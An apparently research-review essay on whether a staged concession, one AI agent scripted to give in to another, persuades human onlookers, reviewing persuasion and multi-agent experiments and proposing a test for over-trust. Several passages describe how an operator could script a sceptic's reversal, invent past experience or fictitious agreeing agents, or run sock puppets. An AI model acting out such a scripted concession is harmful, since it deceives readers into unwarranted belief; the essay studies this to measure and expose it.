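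Some of this spread must come from mixing the two kinds of two-sided message, but describing the message and audience more precisely usually doesn't remove the rest. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at 52 statistically significant averages for which they had specified one condition about the message or audience, and 49 still had prediction intervals that included effects in both directions. Specifying two conditions made little difference. They accept that researchers may not yet have found the conditions that matter, and that combinations of three or more might do better.

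The studies are also small for the effects they are meant to detect. A study needs about 1,200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.08 at the usual level of significance, but the average study of two-sided messages had 188. Many studies this small will miss a real effect, and those that do find one will tend to exaggerate it. If researchers publish studies that find an effect more readily than those that don't, the pooled average will be too high.

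Researchers disagree somewhat about how much selective publication matters in advertising research. Hornik and Miniero found slightly smaller effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, the opposite of what selective publication would produce. But Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) warn that meta-analyses can mislead unless researchers correct for bias, and they arrive at a lower estimate of how well advertising works in general.

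Two messages can both be persuasive even if the average difference between them is small. The one-sided leaflet may already have persuaded half its readers, and O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that their figures don't measure how persuasive messages are in absolute terms. Small differences can also add up. If an operator showed a million homeowners the refutational version instead of the one-sided one, and it worked as well as the average suggests, about 60,000 more would order a heat pump.

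The operator might still gain more by improving the arguments. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures, strong arguments beat weak ones by 0.19 and more evidence beat less by 0.225, both more than twice the advantage of a refutational message. Some of the refutational message's advantage may come from extra evidence. A leaflet that answers an objection gives the reader another reason to buy, so unless the one-sided version includes a comparable extra reason, the experiment can't show whether readers responded to the rebuttal or just to having one more argument.

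### One speaker and no test of the truth

In nearly all of this research, one speaker presents both sides. Sasaki and Inaba's experiment with Yuu included a second speaker, but there is much less research of that kind. The leaflet experiments can't show what B's acceptance adds, because they had no second speaker. We also can't estimate the effect of a staged concession by adding the 0.08 for refutation to separate figures for a second speaker and a change of mind, because O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct evidence on how features of a message combine. In related research on programmes to change behaviour, combinations sometimes did better than single measures, sometimes worse, and sometimes no differently.

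An experimenter could separate these effects by comparing three versions: an exchange with the concession, an exchange without it, and a leaflet by A with the same objections and replies. The difference between the leaflet and the exchange without the concession would show the effect of adding a second speaker.

Like Sasaki and Inaba, these experimenters often choose conclusions they think people should accept, as in the messages about vaccines and binge drinking, so their results can't reveal over-trust. *Using two-sided messages to combat misinformation* (2025) presents the method as a possible way to correct false beliefs. But of the proposed explanations, only greater attention gives much reason to expect the method to work better for true claims than for false ones, because a liar can also seem fair and calm an angry reader.

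O'Keefe argues that good conduct and successful persuasion go together in this case, because a responsible speaker should answer objections and doing so tends to persuade people. That is reassuring if the objections come from someone who wants an answer. But a leaflet writer chooses which objections to include, and so does an operator who scripts B.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters who picks the objection. Suppose a speaker can find a sound answer to any given objection with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. A reader who picks an objection at random and gets a sound answer should raise their belief in the claim from 0.5 to 0.6. Now suppose the speaker looks through five independent objections and presents one it can answer. It will find at least one almost every time for a true claim and 99% of the time for a false one, so the answer should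 leave the reader's belief at about 0.5, even if the objection and answer are the same ones the reader would have seen by picking at random.

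## Speakers who say they changed their minds

If the heat pump leaflet also said, "I used to tell owners of old houses not to bother with one of these," it would be a conversion message, in which the speaker says they used to hold the opposite view. A conversion message is closer to B's "I am convinced" than an ordinary two-sided message is, because the reader learns that somebody who held the objection has dropped it.

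Speakers have long performed conversions on demand. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, mention that people who wanted to join a Puritan church had to tell the congregation the story of their transformation. In "Confessions of a Republican", a 1964 campaign advertisement for President Lyndon Johnson, an actor explained why he was deserting his party.

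*The convert as a credible communicator* (Levine and Valle, 1975) reports an early experiment in which participants received a message against drinking. Most were told that the speaker was a former alcoholic, and the rest that the speaker was a lifelong teetotaller. The former alcoholic spoke either in the first person or impersonally, and had once drunk either about as much as the participant now did or far more. The teetotaller's message was identical to the impersonal one.

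Participants rated the former alcoholic's message as more persuasive than the teetotaller's in all four versions, and thought better of the speaker. They preferred the personal message to the impersonal one, and the extreme drinker to the one who had drunk about as much as they did. The impersonal message had the same wording whoever delivered it, so the speaker's past must have made the difference. But a former alcoholic also knows more about drinking, so participants may have been responding to experience rather than to a change of mind. A message that seems persuasive also may not change how much people drink.

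Donald Dutton reported a related result in 1973, which he called the maverick effect. As Lyons and colleagues describe it, speakers who abandoned a comfortable position seemed more trustworthy and changed more opinions than speakers who kept to their organisation's line.

### Mark Lynas on genetically modified crops

Lyons and colleagues wanted to know whether converts persuade people by seeming more credible or by making their arguments seem stronger. They used a 2013 farming conference talk by Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops. They cut the footage into three clips and showed one to each of 727 American adults.

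In the advocacy clip, Lynas listed four points in favour of GM crops: they need less insecticide, they benefit farmers in developing countries, farmers want them so much that they have pirated them, and the technology is safer and more precise than conventional breeding. In the second clip, he said that he used to believe the opposite on each point and had realised these beliefs were myths. In the third clip, he also gave his reasons for changing his mind. He had come to see his campaign as anti-science, which clashed with his reliance on science when arguing about climate change, and this led him to read the research.

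The table compares the two conversion clips with the advocacy clip. Viewers rated argument strength and credibility on seven-point scales. The attitude scale combined five questions, such as whether viewers would be comfortable eating GM crops, and had a standard deviation of 0.75.

| Clip | Length (min:sec) | Viewers who said Lynas had changed his mind | Argument strength | Credibility | Attitude to GM food |
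|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 1:30 | 54% | – | – | – |
| Conversion mentioned | 1:23 | 92% | +0.28 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Conversion explained | 3:15 | 91% | +0.28 | +0.13 | +0.13 |

Both conversion clips made the arguments seem stronger, and the extra detail in the longer one did not increase the effect. Neither made Lynas seem significantly more credible. Viewers who rated the arguments one point higher scored 0.53 higher on the attitude scale, so the 0.28-point gain in perceived argument strength accounts for a shift of about 0.15 (0.28 × 0.53), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.25. Credibility accounts for only about 0.01.

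In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, Lyons says that people who saw a conversion message had a more favourable attitude to GM foods than people who saw simple advocacy. The evidence for that overall difference is weaker than the evidence about argument strength. Lyons and colleagues report the separate parts of the effect but not the total, so the table's last column adds the parts. These totals are below 0.15 because the conversion clips had slightly negative effects on attitudes apart from those through argument strength and credibility. With about 200 viewers per clip in the main analysis, the 95% margin of error on each total is roughly ±0.15, so neither total is clearly different from zero.

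The order of the questions is another problem. Viewers answered the questions about GM food before rating the arguments, so a viewer who had warmed to GM crops for some other reason could have rated the arguments more highly as a result. One of the ratings asked whether an argument had "helped me feel confident about GM crops", which is close to asking about the viewer's attitude again.

Even a large and certain effect wouldn't show that the change of mind persuaded anyone, because both conversion clips also raised opposing beliefs and rejected them. The experiment had no clip in which Lynas rejected the same myths without describing a change of mind. In terms of the leaflet example, one conversion clip would raise the number of readers who order from 50 in a hundred to about 54, and the other to about 57. The average refutational leaflet raises it to 56 without a convert, so rejecting the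 myths could account for the whole difference.

On the other hand, the comparison may understate how persuasive a conversion can be. More than half the advocacy group also said that Lynas had changed his mind, perhaps because they knew of him or guessed from the question. The conversion clips raised the share who said this by only about 38 percentage points. If the belief is what persuades people, a comparison with viewers who all thought Lynas had always supported GM crops would show an effect about 2.6 times as large.

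The participants may also have had little idea what Lynas had given up. Only 8% said they knew a lot about genetic modification, and 19% thought the issue very or extremely important. A viewer who knows nothing about the campaign against GM crops can't easily tell that Lynas might lose friends or income by leaving it. This could explain why he gained so little credibility while Dutton's mavericks gained some.

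### When changing sides costs the speaker

Audiences can also hold a change of mind against the speaker. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, proposed that people see a moral stance as a stronger commitment than a pragmatic one, and so object more when a leader abandons it. Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, describes one of their 15 studies. Nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who justified a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage either as "a matter of justice" or as a way to avoid the cost of changing government systems. Participants then learned that the politician had switched sides.

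Participants judged the politicians who had started from a moral stance to be more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had started from a pragmatic one, and no braver. Participants who agreed with the new position were only slightly more forgiving. Kreps and colleagues found a similar pattern with managers and business leaders. Their pooled data from nearly 6,000 participants supported it, although the effect was modest and some individual studies found no significant effect.

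These studies compared two kinds of leader who switched, so they don't show that switching is worse than standing firm. Participants also rated the leader rather than the death penalty, and a voter can think a politician hypocritical and still find the new argument convincing. The heat pump question is practical, so B would probably be judged only a little more harshly for reversing on it. The judgment might be harsher if B reversed on whether eating meat is wrong.

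Kellogg Insight reports that the more certain someone sounds, the more a later contradiction surprises people and the more hypocritical the speaker seems. This research concerns people who act against their stated views, which is not quite what B does, but it suggests that an operator who wants B to appeal to the audience after changing its mind should have it begin with doubts instead of a flat denial. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) advises speakers who want to seem less hypocritical to describe the compelling arguments they came across. B does this whenever it says which of A's points persuaded it.

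Columbia Business School's *Former Skeptics Can Be Your Best Spokespeople* (2016) warns that converts become less credible and persuasive if they criticise their former group too much. Eric Johnson, a marketing professor there, suggests that Republicans who oppose their party's candidate in that year's American presidential election can tell themselves that they are still Republicans and that the candidate is not a real Republican. This is expert advice, not an experimental result.

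### What the audience thinks caused the change

The same reversal can look thoughtful or opportunistic, depending on why the audience thinks it happened. Taly Reich and Zakary Tormala tested this in a series of experiments published in 2013. When a source contradicted its earlier opinion and gave strong arguments, people tended to assume that it had thought more about the issue or learned something new, and the contradiction made it more persuasive. When the arguments were weak, people explained the change less favorably, and the advantage shrank or reversed.

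The advantage appeared only when one source had held both opinions and people trusted that source. B meets the first requirement because the same system objects and then agrees. An exchange in which one sceptic fell silent and a different system endorsed the heat pump would not meet it.

This explanation fits the other cases fairly well. In one of the studies by Kreps and colleagues, participants learned that an event such as spending time with a death row inmate had changed the leader's mind. They still thought the leader hypocritical, but also more courageous. A former alcoholic's drinking history gives an obvious reason for the change, and a more extreme history is a better reason. But someone who attacks their former allies may seem to have changed sides because of a grudge.

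Research on how minorities influence majorities suggests the same. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1969 experiment in which two actors sat among four real participants and called blue slides green. When the actors said "green" every time, the participants said it too on 8.4% of trials, compared with 0.25% without actors. When the actors said "green" only two thirds of the time, the participants did so on 1.25% of trials.

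In 1974, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had actors call slides "green" or "green-blue" depending on their brightness. Participants thought these actors were more confident than actors who always said "green", and gave more green answers themselves after hearing them. Actors who changed their answers at random, with no visible reason, had almost no influence. In a staged exchange, A can hold its position while B changes its answer for a stated reason, so each speaker follows a pattern that influenced participants in these experiments.

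The Lynas experiment counts somewhat against this explanation. Lyons and colleagues asked viewers whether Lynas had gathered new information, how thoughtful he was and whether other people had manipulated him, and the answers explained none of the change in attitudes. But the test was weak, because the three questions did not measure a single impression very consistently and many viewers of the advocacy clip also believed that he had changed his mind.

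If audiences do judge a change of mind by its apparent cause, a staged concession can easily mislead them. Sasaki and Inaba's participants saw a doubter hear some arguments and then agree, but they did not see the replacement prompt behind the agreement. Similarly, if A's arguments seem good, the homeowner will probably assume that they caused B to agree, even though an operator had decided the outcome before A wrote anything.

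### Jurors who change sides

A convert like Lynas reports a change that happened elsewhere, but the owner sees B change sides during the argument. Jurors also change sides during the argument in the film *Twelve Angry Men*, where one juror votes to acquit a teenager accused of murder and the other eleven switch their votes one by one. *Group Influence*, a textbook chapter, notes that a lone juror rarely persuades a whole jury in real trials.

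The psychologist Russell Clark based a series of experiments on the film. Participants read about the jury's discussion, and Clark varied whether jurors in the majority defected to the lone dissenter's side. Participants moved further towards acquittal when they learned of defections. These studies are closer to the staged case than the Lynas experiment because the defectors yielded to someone else's arguments and the participants were onlookers.

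Participants had some reason to take the defectors seriously. A juror who defects has heard the same evidence as the others and has to disagree openly with recent allies. But defections may also work by weakening the majority. In a 1976 version of the slide experiment, four actors formed a majority over two real participants. When the actors always said "green", participants agreed on 40% of trials, but when the actors wavered, participants agreed on only 12%. A reader who learns that the majority has split may therefore feel freer to disagree with it, without gaining any reason to think the minority is right.

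That second effect should be small with only two AI systems, since neither is a majority. An operator could recreate it with a panel of twelve agents, and could script eleven of them to switch sides almost as easily as one.

### Conversations that seem overheard

People may also trust an exchange more when they think the speakers don't know anyone is listening. Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger tested this on Stanford students in 1962. During a tour of a psychology laboratory, the students tried "blind listening" to graduate students talking in a lounge next door. Half of the listeners believed that the speakers knew about them, and the other half believed that the speakers didn't.

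Both groups actually heard the same six-minute tape. On it, the speakers discussed the "misconception" that smoking causes lung cancer, described studies that didn't exist, and suggested that smoking might even do some good by releasing tension. A week later, the students answered a health questionnaire that appeared to come from the National Institutes of Health. Those who thought they had overheard the conversation had shifted further towards the speakers' view than the other group.

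Unlike most of the other experiments, this one paired a scripted exchange with a false conclusion, so the extra shift took the students further from the truth. The two groups differed only in what they believed about the speakers, so the comparison also isolates the feature Walster and Festinger cared about. But the tape didn't include a concession, so the experiment can't show whether a change of mind would have added to the shift.

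The homeowner who asks A and B a question knows that both systems are writing for a reader, so the exchange shouldn't seem overheard. It might seem overheard if the owner found it online as a log of two agents working on somebody else's house. An operator could also try to create that impression by having B address A throughout and never mention the owner, but nobody seems to have tested whether that is enough.

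### What a script can reproduce

An operator could write nearly all of these features into B's instructions, whether or not a heat pump would lower the bill. B would open with practical doubts, say that the point about sizing changed its mind, and speak respectfully of people who still disagree.

Lynas had campaigned against GM crops in public, so a sceptical viewer could have looked up what he used to say and worked out what he stood to lose. The owner can't check B in the same way, because B's scepticism was scripted and began only three messages earlier.

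But the past a speaker claims may not have to be real to impress an audience. Levine and Valle only had to tell participants that the speaker was a former alcoholic. An operator could likewise have B claim that it has advised hundreds of homeowners against heat pumps, and a homeowner who doesn't check may be just as impressed as if it were true.

The quality of the arguments is harder to fake, at least when readers can judge it. Reich and Tormala's results suggest that these readers will think less of B if it concedes to a poor answer. But the operator, like the leaflet writer, can choose objections that have good answers.

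## People watching an AI agent being persuaded

In a few experiments, people have watched one AI agent argue another out of its position, much as the homeowner watches A and B. Sasaki and Inaba's experiment comes closest to a staged concession, because the agent being persuaded, Yuu, followed a script when it gave in. Participants' attitudes changed considerably more when Yuu gave in than when it held out. But Yuu's concession made no clear difference compared with having no second agent.

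### How Yuu gave in

Sasaki and Inaba recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and assigned 120 to each of four conditions. Everyone chatted by text with a persuader agent about eating regular meals, balanced meals or both, depending on their answers to an earlier survey. In three conditions, Yuu joined the chat, and Yuu's messages appeared on the participant's side of the screen, opposite the persuader's.

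The persuader made its case over five turns, and in each turn Yuu replied before the participant did. In one exchange, Yuu asked whether adding one dish made much difference, then worried about giving up after three days. At the third turn, the persuader said that even a convenience store salad was a good start. Yuu replied that it felt more at ease and might try for about three days. Yuu's prompts for objecting and for agreeing both included an instruction to help the persuader persuade more effectively, so even its doubts were meant to aid persuasion.

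In two of the conditions, Yuu and the participant first had a friendly five-turn chat about another habit, such as cleaning. Yuu had instructions to win the participant over with empathy and stories about itself, without revealing that persuasion would follow. Yuu told one participant that it piled things up on its desk and kept old towels to use as rags.

Participants rated their eating habits on a five-point scale beforehand and said afterwards how they would like to eat. Sasaki and Inaba treated the difference between the two answers as the change in attitude and reported how much that change differed between pairs of conditions. Subtracting these pairwise differences from one another puts all four conditions on one scale.

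| Condition | Friendly chat first | Attitude change compared with the persuader alone | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuu gave in | Yes | +0.267 | No |
| Persuader alone | No | – | – |
| Yuu gave in | No | −0.158 | No |
| Yuu never gave in | Yes | −0.358 | Yes |

After a friendly chat, participants' attitudes changed by 0.625 points more when Yuu gave in than when it never did, equivalent to five in eight participants moving one step further up the scale. But more than half of this difference arose because a Yuu that held out made the persuader less effective than it was alone. For an operator deciding whether to add a scripted convert, the relevant comparison is with a lone persuader. Adding the convert increased attitude change by 0.267 points after the friendly chat and slightly reduced it without the chat.

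The concession may still have helped. The smallest difference to reach significance was 0.358, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 0.267. The groups also differed in more than the concession, since the people who faced the persuader alone never had the friendly chat.

The Yuu that held out also gave participants more reasons to resist, because it objected for all five turns instead of two. In one exchange it complained that adding vegetables doubled the washing-up, and the participant agreed, adding that eating out meant no washing-up at all. Some of the 0.625 may therefore reflect the objections from the three extra turns, which a Yuu that fell silent after the second turn would not have raised.

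The friendly chat seems to have mattered. When Yuu gave in, participants' attitudes changed by 0.425 points more if it had chatted with them first. But attitudes changed least of all among participants who had chatted with Yuu and then saw it hold out. Perhaps the chat made people more willing to follow Yuu, whether it gave in or held out. Testing this would take a fifth condition in which Yuu held out without chatting first.

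Sasaki and Inaba also had no condition in which Yuu agreed from the start, so their results can't separate the effect of a change of mind from the effect of a second voice in favour.

### The jump at the third turn

The best evidence that Yuu's concession affected participants is that their acceptance jumped when it happened. After the chat, participants reread the transcript and rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each of their own messages. In both conditions where Yuu gave in, these ratings jumped between the second and third turns, when Yuu conceded. The ratings rose more gradually for participants who faced the persuader alone, and did not rise significantly at that point for those who saw Yuu hold out.

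Part of the jump in acceptance was a recovery from a low start. During the first two turns, while Yuu was still objecting, acceptance was notably lower in these conditions than among people who faced the persuader alone. Yuu's agreement may have mostly reversed the effect of its own objections.

The ratings are also easy to influence. Before the experiment, participants practised judging whether an agent had accepted persuasion, using ten examples. After the experiment, they rated both Yuu's acceptance and their own, message by message. Someone who has just noticed Yuu being persuaded may look for, and find, a similar moment in their own messages.

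In one transcript, the participant's acceptance stayed at 1 out of 5 when Yuu gave in, and the participant objected that cheese and tomatoes had become expensive. The persuader suggested cheaper foods and said that poor health leads to medical bills. Yuu agreed again, and the participant's rating rose to 5, with the participant citing the medical bills. Because the persuader's answer and Yuu's agreement arrived together, the rating alone can't show which one raised it. This participant's rating for the naturalness of Yuu's messages also fell from 5 to 2 after the prompt changed, though the average across participants stayed above 4 throughout.

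### Agents that switch sides one at a time

In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) staged two changes of mind in a row. They put 127 people from Britain and the United States in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. Each participant discussed a factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and a matter of preference or values, such as whether customers must always tip at restaurants. Participants marked their position on a scale from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of its four rounds.

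Once it had the participant's position, the software assigned each agent a side. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed with them. The diffusion condition started like the minority condition, but the software replaced the prompt of one agreeing agent in the third round and the other's in the fourth, so that all three then opposed the participant.

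On matters of preference, the condition people were in made little difference. On factual questions, the steady majority moved opinions most, and by the end it had moved them about one standard deviation further than the spreading dissent had (Hedges' g = 1.04). The effect of spreading dissent could not be distinguished from that of a lone dissenter.

However, that measure counts movement in either direction, including by people who moved further from the opposing view. Lee and Lee's statistical model also gives the average movement towards the opposing view. The table shows both measures for the factual questions, in points on the 100-point scale.

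| Condition | Distance moved, after round 2 | Distance moved, after round 4 | Movement towards the opposing view, after round 2 | Movement towards the opposing view, after round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady majority | 29.4 | 39.5 | 10.1 | 16.2 |
| Lone dissenter | 22.2 | 28.5 | 13.0 | 13.7 |
| Spreading dissent | 15.2 | 24.2 | −0.3 | 8.4 |

Most of the gap between the steady-majority and spreading-dissent conditions existed before any agent switched. It was 0.97 standard deviations after the second round and 1.04 after the fourth. People in the spreading-dissent and lone-dissenter conditions had the same experience until the third round, yet by then they already differed by 7 points in distance and 13 in direction. Chance can produce differences that large with 43 people in each group, so the final positions are weak evidence of the switches' effect.

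The change in opinion between the second and fourth rounds is more informative. As the two agents switched, participants moved 8.7 points towards the opposing view, while those with a lone dissenter moved 0.7. The switches may explain this 8-point difference, but the margin of error is roughly 12 points either way, so it could also be due to chance. Lee and Lee found no significant differences between the conditions in how opinions changed over time.

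Even if the effect is real, it may not come from watching agents change their minds. If each agent posted once a round, people read seven opposing messages in the spreading-dissent condition, four in the lone-dissenter condition and twelve in the steady-majority condition. A fair test would match the number of opposing messages and vary only whether the agents who wrote them had started out on the participant's side.

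Participants' confidence raises a similar problem. By the end, people who watched dissent spread had gained 0.77 standard deviations more confidence in their factual answers than people with a lone dissenter. In a workshop paper on the same experiment, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when the information hasn't changed. That would be over-trust, but the confidence gap was already about 0.59 standard deviations before the first switch.

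Participants' comments suggest that they reacted differently to the switches. "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something," one wrote. Another said that seeing more agents use the dissenter's evidence helped them understand the point. A third wrote, "Sudden shift confused me; I aligned publicly but wasn't fully convinced." Some suspected that the agents were jumping on a bandwagon or that somebody had orchestrated the switches, and this suspicion made them resist again. The switches had in fact been orchestrated by replacing the agents' prompts.

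Switching also seems to have made the agents somewhat less credible. People rated the agents as less predictable when dissent spread than when there was a lone dissenter, and on factual questions they also rated them as less competent. This fits the research on politicians who reverse a moral stance, although the agents that switched here also stopped siding with the participant, who may have resented it.

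Unlike in the healthy-eating experiment, the agents in this one sometimes argued for false conclusions. Half of the factual statements were true and half were false, and the agents opposed whatever the participant believed. Someone who correctly said that koalas aren't bears would have faced agents arguing that they are. But Lee and Lee's main analysis combines people who started out right with people who started out wrong, so it doesn't show whether the switches misled people as readily as they corrected them.

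### Watching an exchange and being addressed directly

The homeowner mostly watches A and B argue, whereas Sasaki and Inaba's participants took part in the conversation and could raise their own objections. Watching may be more persuasive. In *Is Two Better than One?* (Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues, 2018), animated agents recommended made-up films. Some participants heard all six arguments from one agent, and others heard three from each of two agents. In another condition, one agent made the case to a second agent, which listened and appeared to be persuaded.

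Kantharaju and colleagues found that participants preferred agents that addressed them directly, trusted them more and called them more persuasive. But participants' preferences changed most when they watched one agent persuade another. Two agents also generally persuaded people better than one, whoever the agents were addressing.

The mismatch between what people reported and how much their attitudes changed matters for measuring over-trust. A homeowner who says that B's agreement made no difference may be wrong. Similarly, the friendly chat increased attitude change when Yuu gave in, but it made no significant difference to how persuasive people thought the persuader was.

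Experiments with robots support the same conclusion. Sasaki and Inaba describe a 2019 study by Sho Kaneko and colleagues, in which people's liking for a topic changed more when they watched a humanoid robot persuade another agent than when the robot spoke to them directly. They also describe *Effects of Demonstrating Consensus Between Robots to Change User's Opinion* (Sakai, Mitsuda and colleagues, 2024), in which people stated an opinion and then watched two robots reach a consensus. This affected how confident they were in their opinion.

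*Investigation of Effects of Discussion Development and Appearance on User's Understanding* reports the largest experiment of this kind, covering 2,925 conversations that visitors had with robots over a month at an exhibition. One robot shared the visitor's opinion and another opposed it. When the opposing robot changed its position to agree with the visitor, the visitor's understanding improved.

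This concession went in the visitor's favour, whereas Yuu and Lee and Lee's agents changed position in ways meant to move people away from their initial views. The homeowner could be in either situation. If they already want a heat pump, B's "I am convinced" confirms their view, and they may have little reason to question it. The exhibition results don't show whether this happens, because a visitor can understand a discussion better without believing its conclusion, and could also end up understanding a mistaken view more clearly.

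Watching might work better than being addressed for several reasons. Someone who isn't the target has less reason to defend their position, and the listening agent may raise a doubt that the viewer would have been embarrassed to raise. Viewers may also take the agent's reaction as a guide to their own. Only the last reason depends on the concession. Kantharaju and colleagues' listening agent never objected to anything, so their result suggests that an agent can help to persuade a viewer without objecting first.

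### Several agents with one view

Once B gives in, two systems recommend a heat pump to the homeowner instead of one. Some of the effect of a concession may come from this extra voice. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of extra voices while keeping the arguments the same. Just over 90 English-speaking adults discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. When there were several agents, they divided up the arguments that a single agent would have presented.

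When the agents disagreed with participants, three agents moved them 0.51 points closer to the agents' position on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved them 0.16 points further away. Five agents did not do significantly better than one, perhaps because participants felt coerced by so much disagreement and resisted. The advantage of three agents over one appeared on only one of the two topics.

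Song and colleagues asked participants whether the agents had influenced them by seeming to have good information or by making them feel that they ought to agree. Adding agents increased the feeling that they ought to agree but did not significantly increase the sense that the agents were well informed. One person with a single agent reported feeling pressure, as did four people with three agents and six with five. One participant compared the agents to a high-school clique.

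Agreement among copies of one model adds little evidence, and these participants were right not to give it much weight. But three agents still moved people's opinions further than one did. People can find it uncomfortable to disagree with several agents even when they see that the extra agents add little evidence.

Social pressure probably affects someone less when they read a finished exchange between A and B, because they don't have to reply to either system. In Song and colleagues' experiment, a host agent announced which agents agreed with one another, and one participant said this briefly made them feel like an outsider. The homeowner might feel something similar if B conceded and then asked them whether they were convinced too.

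More speakers can also make people think harder. Kantharaju and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty, who found that three strong arguments were more persuasive when they came from three people instead of one, while three weak arguments were less persuasive. If this applies to AI agents, splitting a case between A and B should make a strong case more persuasive and a weak one less persuasive. Neither Sasaki and Inaba nor Song and colleagues varied the quality of the arguments to test this.

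The other agents may not have to be there. Sakai, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Presence of Other Robots to Promote Acceptability of Robot Persuasion*, set up small tabletop robots in an Osaka shopping mall, where they offered visitors a souvenir photo with a choice of two backgrounds. In one condition, the robot told visitors about a made-up friend that had chosen a particular background and wanted them to do the same. In another, it said this about ten made-up friends.

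When the robot mentioned no friends, it also recommended nothing, and 47% of visitors chose the background that counted as the recommended one, about what chance would produce. This rose to 66% when the robot recommended a background and mentioned one friend, and to 72% with ten friends, though the difference between one and ten was not significant. Visitors may have been following the recommendation itself, regardless of the friends. To test this, the experimenters would have needed a robot that recommended a background without mentioning anyone else.

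Inventing other AI systems is even easier than scripting a sceptic. An operator who wanted the homeowner to buy a heat pump could have A mention ten invented systems that had at first expressed doubts and later agreed. However, people may ask for better evidence before spending thousands on a heating system than before choosing a photo background.

According to Sasaki and Inaba, a 2009 study by Noriyuki Fujiwara and colleagues found that participants felt more alienated, and were harder to persuade, when more agents tried to persuade them. Sasaki and Inaba therefore put Yuu on the participant's side of the conversation instead of adding a second persuader.

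### Outside the laboratory

People staged arguments online long before language models made it easy. In 2017, Srijan Kumar and colleagues studied sock puppets, which are multiple accounts secretly run by the same person, and described some that argued with each other. An operator with two such accounts can have one pose as a sceptic and give in to the other's arguments. Operators once had to write both sides themselves, but a language model can now do this for thousands of conversations at once.

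Researchers have also used undisclosed AI accounts in a persuasion experiment on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Lee and Lee note that the experiment caused an ethical controversy and that a public backlash led to its withdrawal. The experiment used AI accounts to persuade people, rather than having one AI account give in to another while people watched. The forum would suit that kind of staged concession well, because its users expect people to change their minds and say so in public.

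An operator may not need a second agent to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change others' minds about British policy questions in one-to-one text conversations. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. Coaching the debaters with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them did not make them as persuasive as the AI.

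Among people initially opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. They also found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

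These results concern a single AI persuader, but they bear on how much a staged concession could add. If the persuader is already very effective, a concession may add little, which could be one reason Yuu's concession did not clearly improve on the persuader alone. On the other hand, someone faced with more facts than they can check may rely more on how another listener reacts. An experiment could test this by giving A either a few short arguments or a large amount of information before B gives in.

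None of these cases documents a staged concession between AI agents in real use. The robots at the exhibition conceded in front of the public, but as part of an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with voters, but those conversations are also between an AI and a person. Someone may still have staged a concession between AI agents. A reader can't distinguish a good staged concession from a real one, so outsiders might learn of it only if the operator's instructions leaked.

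### The missing experiment

None of the experiments with agents or robots compares a scripted concession with an unscripted one made by a model. Most also lack the mix of true and false claims needed to test for over-trust.

An experimenter could take several hundred factual claims that readers can't easily check, half of them true. Two models would discuss each claim once, with A arguing for it and B free to concede or hold out. The experimenter would keep every exchange, including those in which B holds out, to avoid the bias that arises when operators publish only the runs they like. The share of true claims to which B concedes would give h1, and the share of false claims to which it concedes would give h0. These two probabilities determine how strongly a real concession supports a claim.

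To create the staged versions, the experimenter would copy each exchange up to B's last message and instruct a model to write a concession in its place. Different readers would then see the same exchange with different endings:

- no ending, with the exchange stopping just before B's last message
- the real ending, in which B concedes or holds out
- the staged concession

All readers would rate how likely the claim is to be true. Since everything before B's last message is identical, comparing the ratings from readers of the same exchange would show how the ending affects belief.

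Suppose, with invented numbers, that B concedes to 50% of true claims and 25% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose also that readers who don't see how the exchange ends give a claim a 60% chance of being true. If every concession is real, reading one should raise that estimate to 75%. If readers know that the experimenter staged a concession in half of the exchanges, but not which ones, reading one should raise the estimate only to 64%. Readers who say 80% in both cases over-trust the concession by 5 points in the first and 16 in the second.

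This calculation assumes that the concession adds information beyond the arguments. If A's last reply already makes B's agreement predictable, the concession adds less, and the formula gives it too much weight. A simpler check would be to take the claims that readers rated at about 80% after a concession and count how many are true. If only 60% are, readers trust those exchanges too much. Comparing these ratings with those for the versions without an ending would show how much of the excess comes from the concession.

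A separate group should read exchanges in which B agrees with A from the start. If these readers end up as convinced as those who see B change its mind, the effect comes from a second voice agreeing, and the change of mind adds nothing. It is equally important to compare true and false claims. A staged concession that raises belief in both equally persuades readers without bringing them closer to the truth. Readers have some protection if they resist the concession when A's answers are poor.

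The effects could be small, so the experiment would need many readers. If readers' ratings of a claim typically vary by 25 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two endings would take about 400 readers per ending, or fewer if each reader rated several claims.

Lee and Lee's data could provide an easier start. They know which of their factual statements were true and when each agent switched, so they could check whether the switches moved people towards the truth or away from it. But they produced every switch by replacing the agent's prompt, so the data include no real changes of mind for comparison.

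## Why language models give way in argument

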